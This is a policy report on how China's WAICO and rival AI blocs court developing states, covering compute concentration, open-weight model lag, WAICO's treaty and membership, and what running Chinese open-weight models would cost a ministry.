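# Rival blocs courting the Global South with AI access, and what excluding developing states from a superhuman AI advisor would do

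## Access to advanced AI and the states that depend on others for it

Most governments get advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from abroad. A few companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the leading models, so the governments of other countries depend on what those companies and their home governments will supply. Many of these countries belong to the Global South, a loose political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Writers disagree about whether the label covers China, and some even include Russia.

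Suppliers now compete to provide AI to developing states. China has the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that dates from July 2026, and the United States has Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals. Dhanani (2026) writes in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that India and the Gulf states are expanding their offers too. The competition so far concerns present-day AI. A harder question is whether developing states would turn to a rival if a Western-controlled system later gave better advice than any human expert and they could not use it, and whether that would matter for the Western system.

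### What it takes to use AI

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful outputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them, and compute needs electricity. To make much use of a model, a tax office or clinic also needs applications built on top of it. Energy, chips, data centres, models and applications together form the AI stack, and a country can be strong in one layer but have nothing in another.

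Companies let others use their models in two main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the owner's servers and users send it questions over the internet, so the owner, or a government with authority over the owner, can withdraw the service. With an open-weight model, the owner publishes the model file, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that the owner cannot later switch off. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Of these, 45 were released through an interface to the developer's own servers, the most common form of release.

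"Open" AI models offer less than the label suggests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A government that downloads such a model can run and adapt it, but cannot rebuild it from scratch and has to wait for someone else to make the next one.

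### How few suppliers there are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* draws on customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf. Epoch AI also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

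The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. China is therefore short of the AI compute that many poorer countries would most like to receive from it. Some widely quoted figures put China much closer to the United States, but they include ordinary data centres, which do work such as storing photographs and running payrolls. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* gave the two countries together 86% of global data-centre capacity. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) relays Microsoft's breakdown, which cites International Energy Agency estimates of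 53.7 gigawatts for the United States and 31.9 for China.

The gap is smaller in AI models. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and France, Canada, Britain and Hong Kong with one each. The list is curated, so it shows a pattern, not a full count. Companies made more than nine in ten of the listed models, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone made 42. Microsoft found only seven countries with a model among the top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Israel. Apart from China, none of the seven is a developing country.

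The leading AI laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, although their share may grow considerably within a few years. A government with money can therefore rent some of the remaining capacity, but the owner of the chips can withdraw access. Many countries have few or no AI chips within their borders. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) uses a division that grew out of a worldwide census of AI chips in public clouds: a "Compute North" with enough chips to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly just run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

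### A ladder of access

Governments that dislike this dependence often say they want "sovereign AI". *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines the term as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law while keeping enough control over data, compute, model adaptation and safety measures. It also treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, which is useful because hardly any state can have all of it. Five positions cover most of the range, and the highest involves a consortium, a group of states that jointly owns, funds or governs an AI system or the means to build one.

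| Position | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Reliance on a foreign supplier | The country falls behind those that have the technology |
| Revocable customer | Falling behind, while the supplier stays willing | The supplier or its government ends the service or changes the terms |
| Holder of a downloadable model | A cut-off, since nobody can recall the copies | The copy ages, and the next version may stay private |
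| Host of a data centre | A shortage of machines at home | The operator answers to another government, and new chips come from abroad |
| Voting member of a consortium | Having no say over rules, prices and admission | Larger members outvote it, or the state where the machines stand ignores the vote |

A state that runs its own copy of a model, rather than being a customer of a foreign provider, gets more secure access but a weaker model, and the gap can be measured. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average lag in early 2026 at four months.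 So a state that refuses to depend on anyone's servers gives up something like three or four months of progress, provided it has the hardware to run the model. For many purposes that is a small loss. The loss is greater in computer security, where Barry found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

A data centre on national soil may give a state less control than a downloaded file does if a foreign company runs it. Under the nationality principle, a state can claim authority over its own companies wherever they operate, and both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects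 but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies operated 5% by value.

These numbers are rough. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and use money as a proxy for computing capacity. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, and they think they have undercounted the Chinese share. Still, the finding shows that the ladder is not a simple ranking. A country whose only data centre belongs to an American cloud company can lose access to it if the US government orders the company to cut it off, while a neighbour running an open-weight model on a few machines of its own cannot lose the model that way. The rungs work best in combination, because a country needs both a model and machines to run it on.

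Only states with the highest level of access have any say in decisions about the next model, including who may use it and on what terms.

### The superhuman advisor

How much a state's level of access matters depends on how good the best system is. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible future AIs by how they would act. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives his types: an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly pursuing long-term goals. A superhuman advisor, which does not exist today, would be an oracle that answers questions better than any human expert.

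People have long disputed whether anyone could build a superhuman AI advisor without hidden aims. The guide quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that answering hard questions requires goals, because the system has to steer its own learning and pick good answers out of a huge number of bad ones. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a design to avoid this problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it "Scientist AI" and describes it as non-agentic, meaning that it pursues no goals in the world. One part generates theories that explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

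*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that begins with a prior, P₀, which assigns probabilities to statements about the world before seeing any evidence. Given a dataset Dₙ of n examples, the ideal answer comes from the updated probabilities, Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ). Asked how likely y is in context x, the trained predictor returns Q(y | x), its approximation of Pₙ(y | x). To keep the predictor from acquiring goals, the dataset marks most texts as things that somebody claimed, so that it explains human desires without adopting them, and training never rewards an answer for what happens after people act on it. On stated assumptions, the paper proves that training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor. It sets out requirements for such a system but gives no finished method for preparing the data.

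For a state on the outside, the proof's most important limit is that it does not cover people who use an honest predictor to do harm. The 2025 paper describes one way they could do this, which is to turn the advisor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach some goal and feeding back the results. *Risks and mitigation strategies*, an earlier study of oracles, also acknowledges that owners could use them selfishly or destructively. The system is designed to withhold an answer when it predicts that giving it would raise the risk of harm above a set threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold and decide which harms count, and a state that is only a customer would have no part in those decisions.

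There are reasons to think access to such an advisor would matter more than access to present models, though they are inferences, since nobody has seen how states behave around one. The plainest is that the advisor would be harder to replace. A government that loses a hosted model today can hire experts or download a model a few months older. If the lost system were better than every expert, hiring would not replace it, and there might be nothing comparable to download. A state without the advisor would also be worse off if others had it. For example, a finance ministry would negotiate its debts from a weaker position if its creditors had the advisor than if nobody did. Finally, one of the three uses that Bengio and colleagues foresee for Scientist AI is helping to build still more capable AI safely, so those with access could use it to extend their lead.

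The best reason to doubt all this is that open-weight models lag only briefly behind closed ones. If the lag is still three months when the first superhuman advisor appears, as it may well be, exclusion would harm developing states only for those months. But Raschka compared only publicly available models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A comparison like his would miss an advisor that its owners never released.

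### Three questions for the cases

The fear about excluding developing states rests on three claims: that excluded states will join a rival consortium, that they will make the rival stronger, and that this will make the original advisor less legitimate or less safe. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own test.

**Do excluded states join a rival?** They can, but they can also go without, find a third supplier, run an open-weight model, or hedge, which means taking part in rival arrangements at once to avoid depending on either. Hedging is hard if a supplier sets an exclusivity condition, which requires its partner to stay out of the other side's arrangement. Even without such a condition, hedging may be hard in some layers of the stack. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese data-centre operators in only five countries: Chile,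 Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. The most useful evidence is how governments have responded when a supplier courted them or cut them off.

Developing states that join a bloc would probably not add much to its computing power. All countries other than the United States and China combined have less than a fifth of the world's AI compute, and the poorer ones have very little of that. They could bring other things, such as electricity, minerals, data, customers and votes in international bodies. They would also expect something in return, usually capacity building, meaning the training, funding, computing power and technical help that let a country use or develop AI itself. Providing this to many members could be a burden for a bloc leader that is short of chips.

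**Does that make the original advisor less legitimate or less safe?** An advisor is legitimate to the extent that the people and governments it affects accept its operators' right to run it. It is safe to the extent that it does not cause serious harm, whether through its own faults, theft or misuse. An advisor can be one without the other. Much of the world might resent an advisor that never hurt anyone. And even if every government accepted the operators' right to run their advisor, a rival that rushed its own system into service could frighten the operators into cutting their tests short.

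## China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is the closest yet to a rival bloc that excluded states might join. China founded and hosts it, most of its members are developing countries, and it is based on a treaty, whereas Pax Silica is non-binding. But members of a bloc would have to build AI together to compete with a superhuman advisor, and WAICO's members have so far agreed only to much looser cooperation.

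### From a speech in 2023 to a treaty in 2026

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. A day earlier the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, and several lines of the AI initiative look like a response to those limits. China opposed technological monopolies, exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. It also wanted developing countries to have more say in AI governance, and it supported talks within the United Nations (UN) on a new international institution to govern AI.

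SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* traces WAICO to two of the Initiative's principles, respect for national sovereignty and the treatment of AI as a global public good developed under the UN. SESEC, a project that keeps a European standards expert in China, sees WAICO as the result of years of Chinese work on an alternative to the existing rules.

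The Initiative had no members, staff or budget. Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a yearly trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that China provisionally planned to put the headquarters in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese foreign ministry said that the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on the day of Li's speech, three days after the United States published its own AI action plan.

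On 1 November 2025, Xi himself promoted the proposal in Gyeongju, South Korea, to the leaders of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies that includes the United States. President Trump had already left the country. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions that meeting and reports that, at a press conference on 17 June 2026, Chinese officials presented a white paper on global governance and said preparations for the organization were speeding up.

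Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists some senior officials among them: deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan; Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs; and a deputy chief of staff from the Russian president's office. The next day Xi called WAICO a response to the Global South. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

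The path was less direct than Guterres's phrase suggests. China backed talks inside the UN about a new institution in 2023, but in 2026 it founded one outside the UN, by a separate treaty, in Shanghai.

### What is in the Action Plan

The Action Plan is a thirteen-point statement in which the Chinese government calls on all parties to act. On paper, the government asks no more of itself than of other states. None of the points includes a funding amount or a deadline. Several are general, such as those on using AI in industry, having public services adopt it first, and saving energy and water. Six directly concern what a developing state could hope to get.

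| Field | What China calls for | What the plan leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | More clean power, networks, computing power and data centres worldwide, with common standards for computing power | Who builds them and who pays |
| Open source | Open-source communities across borders, shared technical documents, free movement of non-sensitive technology | Who decides what is sensitive, and whether companies must keep publishing models |
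| Data | Lawful, orderly and free flow of data, better and more varied datasets, perhaps a global sharing platform | The terms on which data leaves a country |
| Standards | Faster work on technical standards through existing international bodies | Whether anyone has to adopt the results |
| Safety | Risk assessment, different rules for different levels of risk, testing, sharing of information about threats | What level of risk is too high, and who may stop a project |
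| Capacity building | Joint laboratories, training, shared datasets, mutual recognition of safety tests | How much of each, and for whom |

The infrastructure point covers what poor countries most lack, but China would find it the hardest to honour because it is short of AI chips itself. China could more easily provide power stations and networks, which Chinese companies have long built abroad. These would make a country more attractive for data centres, though it would still need chips. The common standards could also help China commercially. Developers write most AI software for Nvidia's chips, and a buyer could switch to Huawei more easily if the same software ran on both.

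Chinese companies already release downloadable open-source models such as Kimi. But those companies decide whether to release the next version, and the Action Plan does not promise that they will. Its limit to non-sensitive technology would also give the Chinese government a reason to hold back a model it considered dangerous or strategically valuable. A superhuman advisor would surely count as both. This is an inference from one word, "non-sensitive", but it suggests that excluded states might not be able to rely on China to share such a model later.

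The plan's point on data would help speakers of languages that AI companies have neglected, because models trained on little Swahili or Lao tend to be poor at those languages. But data is one of the few things that a state without chips can offer an AI developer, so a state that shares its medical or farming records freely has less to bargain with afterwards. China calls for data to flow freely but adds the words "lawful" and "orderly", which leave each government room to keep records at home.

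For standards, the Action Plan names the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and two bodies outside the UN, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Western governments and companies take part in all three, so China was not proposing a separate Chinese set of standards, at least in this document. Standards from these bodies are mostly voluntary until a law or a buyer's contract requires them.

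Like the European Union's AI Act, the Action Plan calls for stricter rules for riskier systems. It also calls for more research into making models interpretable, meaning that people can work out why a model gave a particular answer. The European law provides for fines, while the Action Plan includes no penalties, inspections or limits on how capable a model may become. This is normal for a policy statement, but it means that a developer could comply with the plan while doing almost anything.

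Capacity building is the most detailed of the six. China encourages the leading AI countries, of which there are really only two, to set up laboratories with developing countries, train people, hold events that match buyers with suppliers, and accept one another's safety tests. Accepting a test done elsewhere would save a lot of money for a small state with no testers of its own, but the state would have to trust the tester.

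So nearly everything in the plan is an aspiration or, at most, encouragement to others. WAICO is the July 2025 proposal that China did carry through.

### The founding agreement

Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair". According to SESEC, its two main organs are a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Any state can join. The Council may set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. It may also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, so the United States or the European Union could ask to follow the discussions without joining.

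Companies seem to have no formal role in the organisation. A year before the signing, an opinion piece in Chinese state media (CGTN, 2025) praised the planned organisation for giving corporations votes. Later accounts of the agreement mention only states and intergovernmental organisations, so either China dropped the idea or the piece was wrong.

The value of a seat in WAICO is hard to judge because the public accounts omit the terms a small country would most want to know. 第一财经's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), from the Shanghai business outlet Yicai, lists decision-making procedures and membership rules among the agreement's contents but does not describe the procedures. Neither the ministry nor SESEC gives the voting rule, the budget, the withdrawal terms, the number of ratifications needed for entry into force or the process for settling disputes.

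The voting rule could change the organisation's character. If the Council works by consensus, Lesotho could block a decision, but so could China or Russia. Under one vote per state and a simple majority, the African and Latin American members together would be within one vote of a majority among the first 37 members. If votes are weighted by financial contribution, China, as host, would have far more weight than any other member. China has used weighted voting before, at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank it founded in Beijing. It holds about a quarter of the votes there, and the biggest decisions need three quarters, so China can block them alone.

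Most members are poor, and if China funds most of the organisation's staff and programmes, it will have a large say in what they do, whatever the voting rule. Many international organisations have a dominant donor, but a developing country that joined to avoid depending on one supplier would want to know whether it had become dependent on China instead.

The accounts by the ministry, Yicai and SESEC mention no binding duty for members to test their models, report accidents, share data or adopt a standard. Yicai's report suggests the omission is deliberate. It describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says joining will not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place unnecessary constraints on its AI development.

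This assurance means that WAICO has no exclusivity condition, at least by the Chinese account, so a government can sign the agreement and go on buying American services. Since a country gives up nothing by joining, membership is a poor sign of loyalty to a bloc. The assurance would also make it awkward for WAICO to tell a member to stop training a dangerous model, and none of the accounts suggests that it would have the power to.

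### Whether members get access to AI

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional body of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists "increasing access to AI technologies and services" among WAICO's objectives. But listing access as an objective does not entitle members to it. The published accounts mention no model that members may use, no computing power set aside for them and no protection for a member whose supplier cuts it off.

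The programme instead has three priorities, which 第一财经 reported three days after the signing. The first is capacity building through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. The second is for WAICO to match supply with demand, which might mean putting a health ministry that wants software for reading X-rays in touch with a company that makes it. This priority also includes encouraging shared open-source projects and "AI+", China's name for adding AI to ordinary industries. The third is support for the UN, particularly the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

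Much of this comes from the Action Plan, which already included joint training and events to match buyers with suppliers. But in July 2025 Ma Zhaoxu expected WAICO to begin with technical and ethical guidelines. A year later, training and practical projects came first, and the second priority mentioned policy consensus only as a basis for cooperation. The change may be because governments that disagree about what AI should be allowed to say can still agree that their civil servants need AI training.

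Matching members with suppliers would probably favour Chinese companies. Microsoft found seven countries with a model among the world's top 200, and China is the only one of them in WAICO, so a member looking for a supplier through the organisation would mostly meet Chinese ones. The buyer might not mind if the software fitted the need and the price was fair. But it would still be a customer, and it could lose access if the service ran on Chinese servers.

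WAICO's members have seats in an organisation that, as far as anyone has announced, owns no model or data centre. Non-members can download the same Kimi file. WAICO membership therefore does not provide the highest level of access, which voting members of a consortium have.

The Council could perhaps change this, since its power to create subsidiary bodies might allow it to set up a shared data centre or a project to train a joint model. Nobody has proposed doing so, and the chips would have to come from China, which is short of them, or from American companies, which would need their government's permission. WAICO seems more likely to host negotiations for a consortium than to become one.

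### The 5,000 training places

China made the most definite offer at the July conference, pledging 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. A security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing counted the specialised training among the conference's main results (Tsinghua CISS, 2026).

A thousand places a year, shared equally among WAICO's members other than China, would come to only about 27 people per country. The real figure would be lower because the places are for developing countries in general. Dominica, with fewer than 100,000 people, could send most of the officials who will ever work on AI policy there, but the places would make little difference in Indonesia, which has about 280 million people.

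The length and content of the courses matter at least as much as the number. A two-week policy seminar and a year in a laboratory would each count as one training place, but only the year in a laboratory would produce someone able to adapt a model for a tax office. Even a well-trained engineer needs machines to work on, and a country in the "Compute Desert" has none. Some of the engineers would probably leave for a country that has them, as skilled people from poor countries often do.

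China has published little about delivery. On 9 November 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a Xinhua report. He did not say how many people had been trained. Less than four months had passed since the pledge, so the missing figure is not evidence of failure, but for now the training places should be treated as promised rather than delivered.

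### Who has joined

SESEC places thirteen of the 29 original signatories in Asia (counting Russia), ten in Africa, four in Latin America and two, Belarus and Serbia, in Europe. Eight more countries signed in late July, Dominica on the 30th and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on the 31st, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats in China signed for the other six.

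That brought the total to 37 by early August. It reached 38 by 19 August and was still 38 in mid-November. WAICO gained nine members in its first five weeks and apparently none in the next three months, although China kept inviting more.

SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that WAICO's members cover nearly half of the world's land and people. Ordinary population figures put their share of the world's people lower, at around two-fifths, and China alone accounts for more than 40% of the members' combined population. Size is a poor guide to what the members could build, because China has all but a small share of their AI compute. Much of the little AI compute outside the United States and China is in Europe, Japan and the Gulf, where WAICO's only members are Oman and Iran.

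Its political weight is greater, because its members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Ethiopia, Kenya and Vietnam, each of which has influence in its region. But no member of the European Union is on the list of 37, nor is the United States, Japan or South Korea. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are missing too, so China evidently could not bring in even all of its partners in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

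WAICO's membership list gives only weak support to the idea that exclusion pushes states towards a rival. Russia, Iran and Cuba have long been under American sanctions and had little hope of buying the best American AI, so they had nothing to lose by joining and gained partners. Most of the other large members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, faced no comparable sanctions and could deal with both sides, so an American embargo cannot explain why they signed.

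### Ratification and the wait for a start

If a treaty requires ratification, a government that signs it is bound by its terms only after it confirms the signature under its own law and enough other governments do the same for the treaty to enter into force. Until then, it has a looser duty not to undermine the treaty's purpose.

China's legislature voted to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Guo said China was the first country to ratify it. Three days before the vote, an official of China's planning commission had said work to get WAICO operating was under way, according to a technology news report, IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程* (2026). Guo said much the same after the vote, but he did not mention a secretary-general, a Council meeting or a second ratification. SESEC had earlier described WAICO's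 leadership and governance as unfinished.

In early December, WAICO had a headquarters city and a list of founders but had not announced a head or a first meeting. It is not late by the standards of similar bodies. The International Organization for Mediation, which China set up in Hong Kong, opened in October 2025, almost five months after governments signed its convention. If another six months pass with few ratifications, that will be better evidence of how seriously the signatories take WAICO than the ceremony was.

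### Beijing's case

经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, says developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance, which it calls fragmented and far behind the technology. It cites the ratification, less than four months after the signing, as proof that China acts quickly. CGTN (2026) describes WAICO as a concrete response to the Global South's call to close the gap in digital technology and AI.

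The complaint about representation is sound. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven leading international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN. SESEC compares WAICO with the older Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which developed around the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. WAICO does for developing states roughly what the Partnership did for rich ones. Guterres expressed support at the conference, saying "Every nation needs a seat at the table". He also called open source an important route to wider access and praised China's experience with open models, according to *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026), a report from the Chinese news outlet Caixin (财新网).

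China's complaint about fragmentation is weaker because China has itself founded a new organisation. It can reply that WAICO's third priority is to support the UN, and that Guterres attended the signing, which he probably would not have done if he saw WAICO as a competitor. But governments with small foreign ministries can send few people to meetings about AI. If they send people to WAICO who would otherwise have gone to UN talks, WAICO will weaken the UN's work instead of supporting it.

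Members have said less about their reasons for joining. Xinhua reported that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI. Such praise is expected at a launch, and Kazakhstan has also joined an American-led arrangement. The terms of membership suggest more practical motives. Members get a vote of some kind, possibly a share of the training, and a way to meet suppliers, and they seem to have to do very little in return. A government that is hedging would have little reason not to join.

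### What the critics fear

The most common worry is that WAICO will spread Chinese standards. SESEC likens it to the Belt and Road Initiative and does not settle whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* under design and testing standards.

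China can fairly reply that the Action Plan sends standards through bodies where Western countries also sit, and that WAICO apparently cannot compel anyone. But standards can spread without compulsion. An official who has trained on Chinese systems will find it natural to buy them, and a ministry that has built its applications around one model will write its next contract to suit that model. Over ten years, this could do more to spread standards than a treaty clause. American companies benefit in the same way wherever people learn on their products. Observers would learn more from what members buy than from their votes in the Council.

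A second criticism concerns values. In July 2025 the US State Department warned that China might export "techno-authoritarian governance". CGTN replied that the charge was perhaps "more reflex than reasoned", because WAICO was open in structure and in line with the UN's Global Digital Compact. That reply doesn't answer the charge, because an organisation can admit every state and still recommend rules that make it easier for governments to watch their citizens. One contributor to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of comments from a Central European institute that studies Asia, argues that WAICO exists to make Beijing's alternative to rights-based governance look normal, and that Serbia's early membership should worry the rest of Europe.

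The evidence for that is thin so far because WAICO has not yet issued any rules, but its emphasis on sovereignty suggests it will be slow to criticise what members do with AI at home. Many governments would join for that reason, including some democracies tired of foreign criticism.

The same contributor concedes that China's bid for leadership is for now "more aspirational than impactful". This third criticism is hard to reconcile with the other two, since an organisation with little money and no powers can hardly remake the world's rules. Another contributor suggests a way to resolve the conflict, which is that critics may be wrong to start by treating WAICO as a body that sets norms. The order of WAICO's priorities supports this reading. If WAICO matters in five years, it will probably be because it has trained people and arranged contracts, and any influence over rules will have been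 a by-product of that work.

A developing country shut out of a superhuman advisor would want a comparable system, or at least the nearest substitute, and WAICO has promised neither. For now, the substitute China can supply comes from companies such as Moonshot, and it is available to countries whether or not they belong to WAICO.

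## Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to American AI services

Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is free to download, and a health ministry could keep its copy even if relations with China worsened. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer their best models only as hosted services. If one of those companies or the US government ended a country's access, a Chinese model would be the obvious replacement, and the country would not have to join a bloc to get it. The quality of that replacement would depend on what the ministry could do with the model and on whether Chinese companies kept publishing new ones.

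### What comes with the file

Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model and grants these permissions perpetually and irrevocably. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the equally permissive MIT licence. Moonshot added a condition for Kimi K2 in 2025 that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. Few ministries would reach either threshold. A company can set stricter terms for its next model, but the original licence still applies to the version already released.

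Users can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a small set of their own examples. Mbugua Njihia, a Kenyan technology expert, says in Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) that this lets developers adapt a model to local languages without building one from scratch. CRI Online's *非洲的开发者们更愿意使用中国AI模型* (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster's summary of a New York Times article, describes a Ugandan coffee farmer who discusses his crops with the help of Sunflower, a language model built on Qwen3. African developers in the article compared using a Chinese model to owning a house and using a closed American one to renting. American companies also let customers fine-tune some hosted models, but the adapted version stays on the company's servers, and customers lose it if their account closes.

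### What the ministry still needs

A government that downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to run it. Michael Michie, who runs a Kenyan AI start-up, told Xinhua that Kenya has few of the processors AI needs, so models that use less computing power are easier to run there. The strongest Chinese models use a lot. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, the model fills 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take ten of them. Running it takes additional memory, so a ministry would want sixteen, or two standard servers. These would draw roughly 20 kilowatts before cooling. That is a small load for a capital city, but the supply has to be steady, and someone has to repair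 the servers when they fail.

Most governments would rent the chips instead, which would bring back some of the dependence that downloading the model removed. If the owner cut off access, the ministry would still have its model but couldn't run it until it found another supplier.

A country using Chinese open-weight models would also depend on Moonshot or Alibaba for the next version. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, says China's AI industry makes little profit because publishing open models relies largely on future revenue. A company short of money might charge for its best model and withhold the weights.

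### A ministry's monthly bill

Suppose a ministry's 10,000 officials each send a model twenty requests a month. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text often a little shorter than an English word. If each request contains 5,000 tokens of documents and instructions, and each answer is 1,000 tokens, the ministry uses 1 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month.

For the hosted Chinese model, the example uses DeepSeek's price from Xinhua's *Chinese AI firms support local large language model development in emerging markets* (2026). DeepSeek charged the same price in early 2025, so the figure may be out of date. The American price is what Anthropic charged in 2025 for Sonnet, its mid-range model. The example assumes that the ministry rents chips around the clock, or 730 hours a month, at $3 an hour per chip.

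| Option | Price used | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted American model | $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output tokens | $6,000 |
| Hosted DeepSeek | $0.27 and $1.10 | $490 |
| Kimi K3 on sixteen rented chips | $3 per chip per hour | $35,040 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model on one rented chip | $3 per chip per hour | $2,190 |

The example also assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens for the same work, and it leaves out taxes, discounts, data storage and staff. Two extra engineers at $2,000 a month each would make the small rented model slightly more expensive than the American service. Models also tend to need more tokens per word for languages that were rare in their training data, so a ministry working in Luganda would pay more for hosted services than one working in English.

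Running Kimi K3 independently costs almost six times as much as the American service and about seventy times as much as hosted DeepSeek. The rent is fixed regardless of use, so it would equal the American bill if the ministry made about 1.2 million requests a month. It would equal the DeepSeek bill at about 14 million, but sixteen chips might not keep up with that many requests during office hours.

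The low prices that attract developers are therefore mostly for hosted access, which DeepSeek or the Chinese government could withdraw. A ministry that wants a model nobody can take away has to pay for machines or settle for a smaller model. American companies also sell small, cheap models. At OpenAI's 2025 price for GPT-5 mini, $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, the same work would cost $650, not much more than with DeepSeek.

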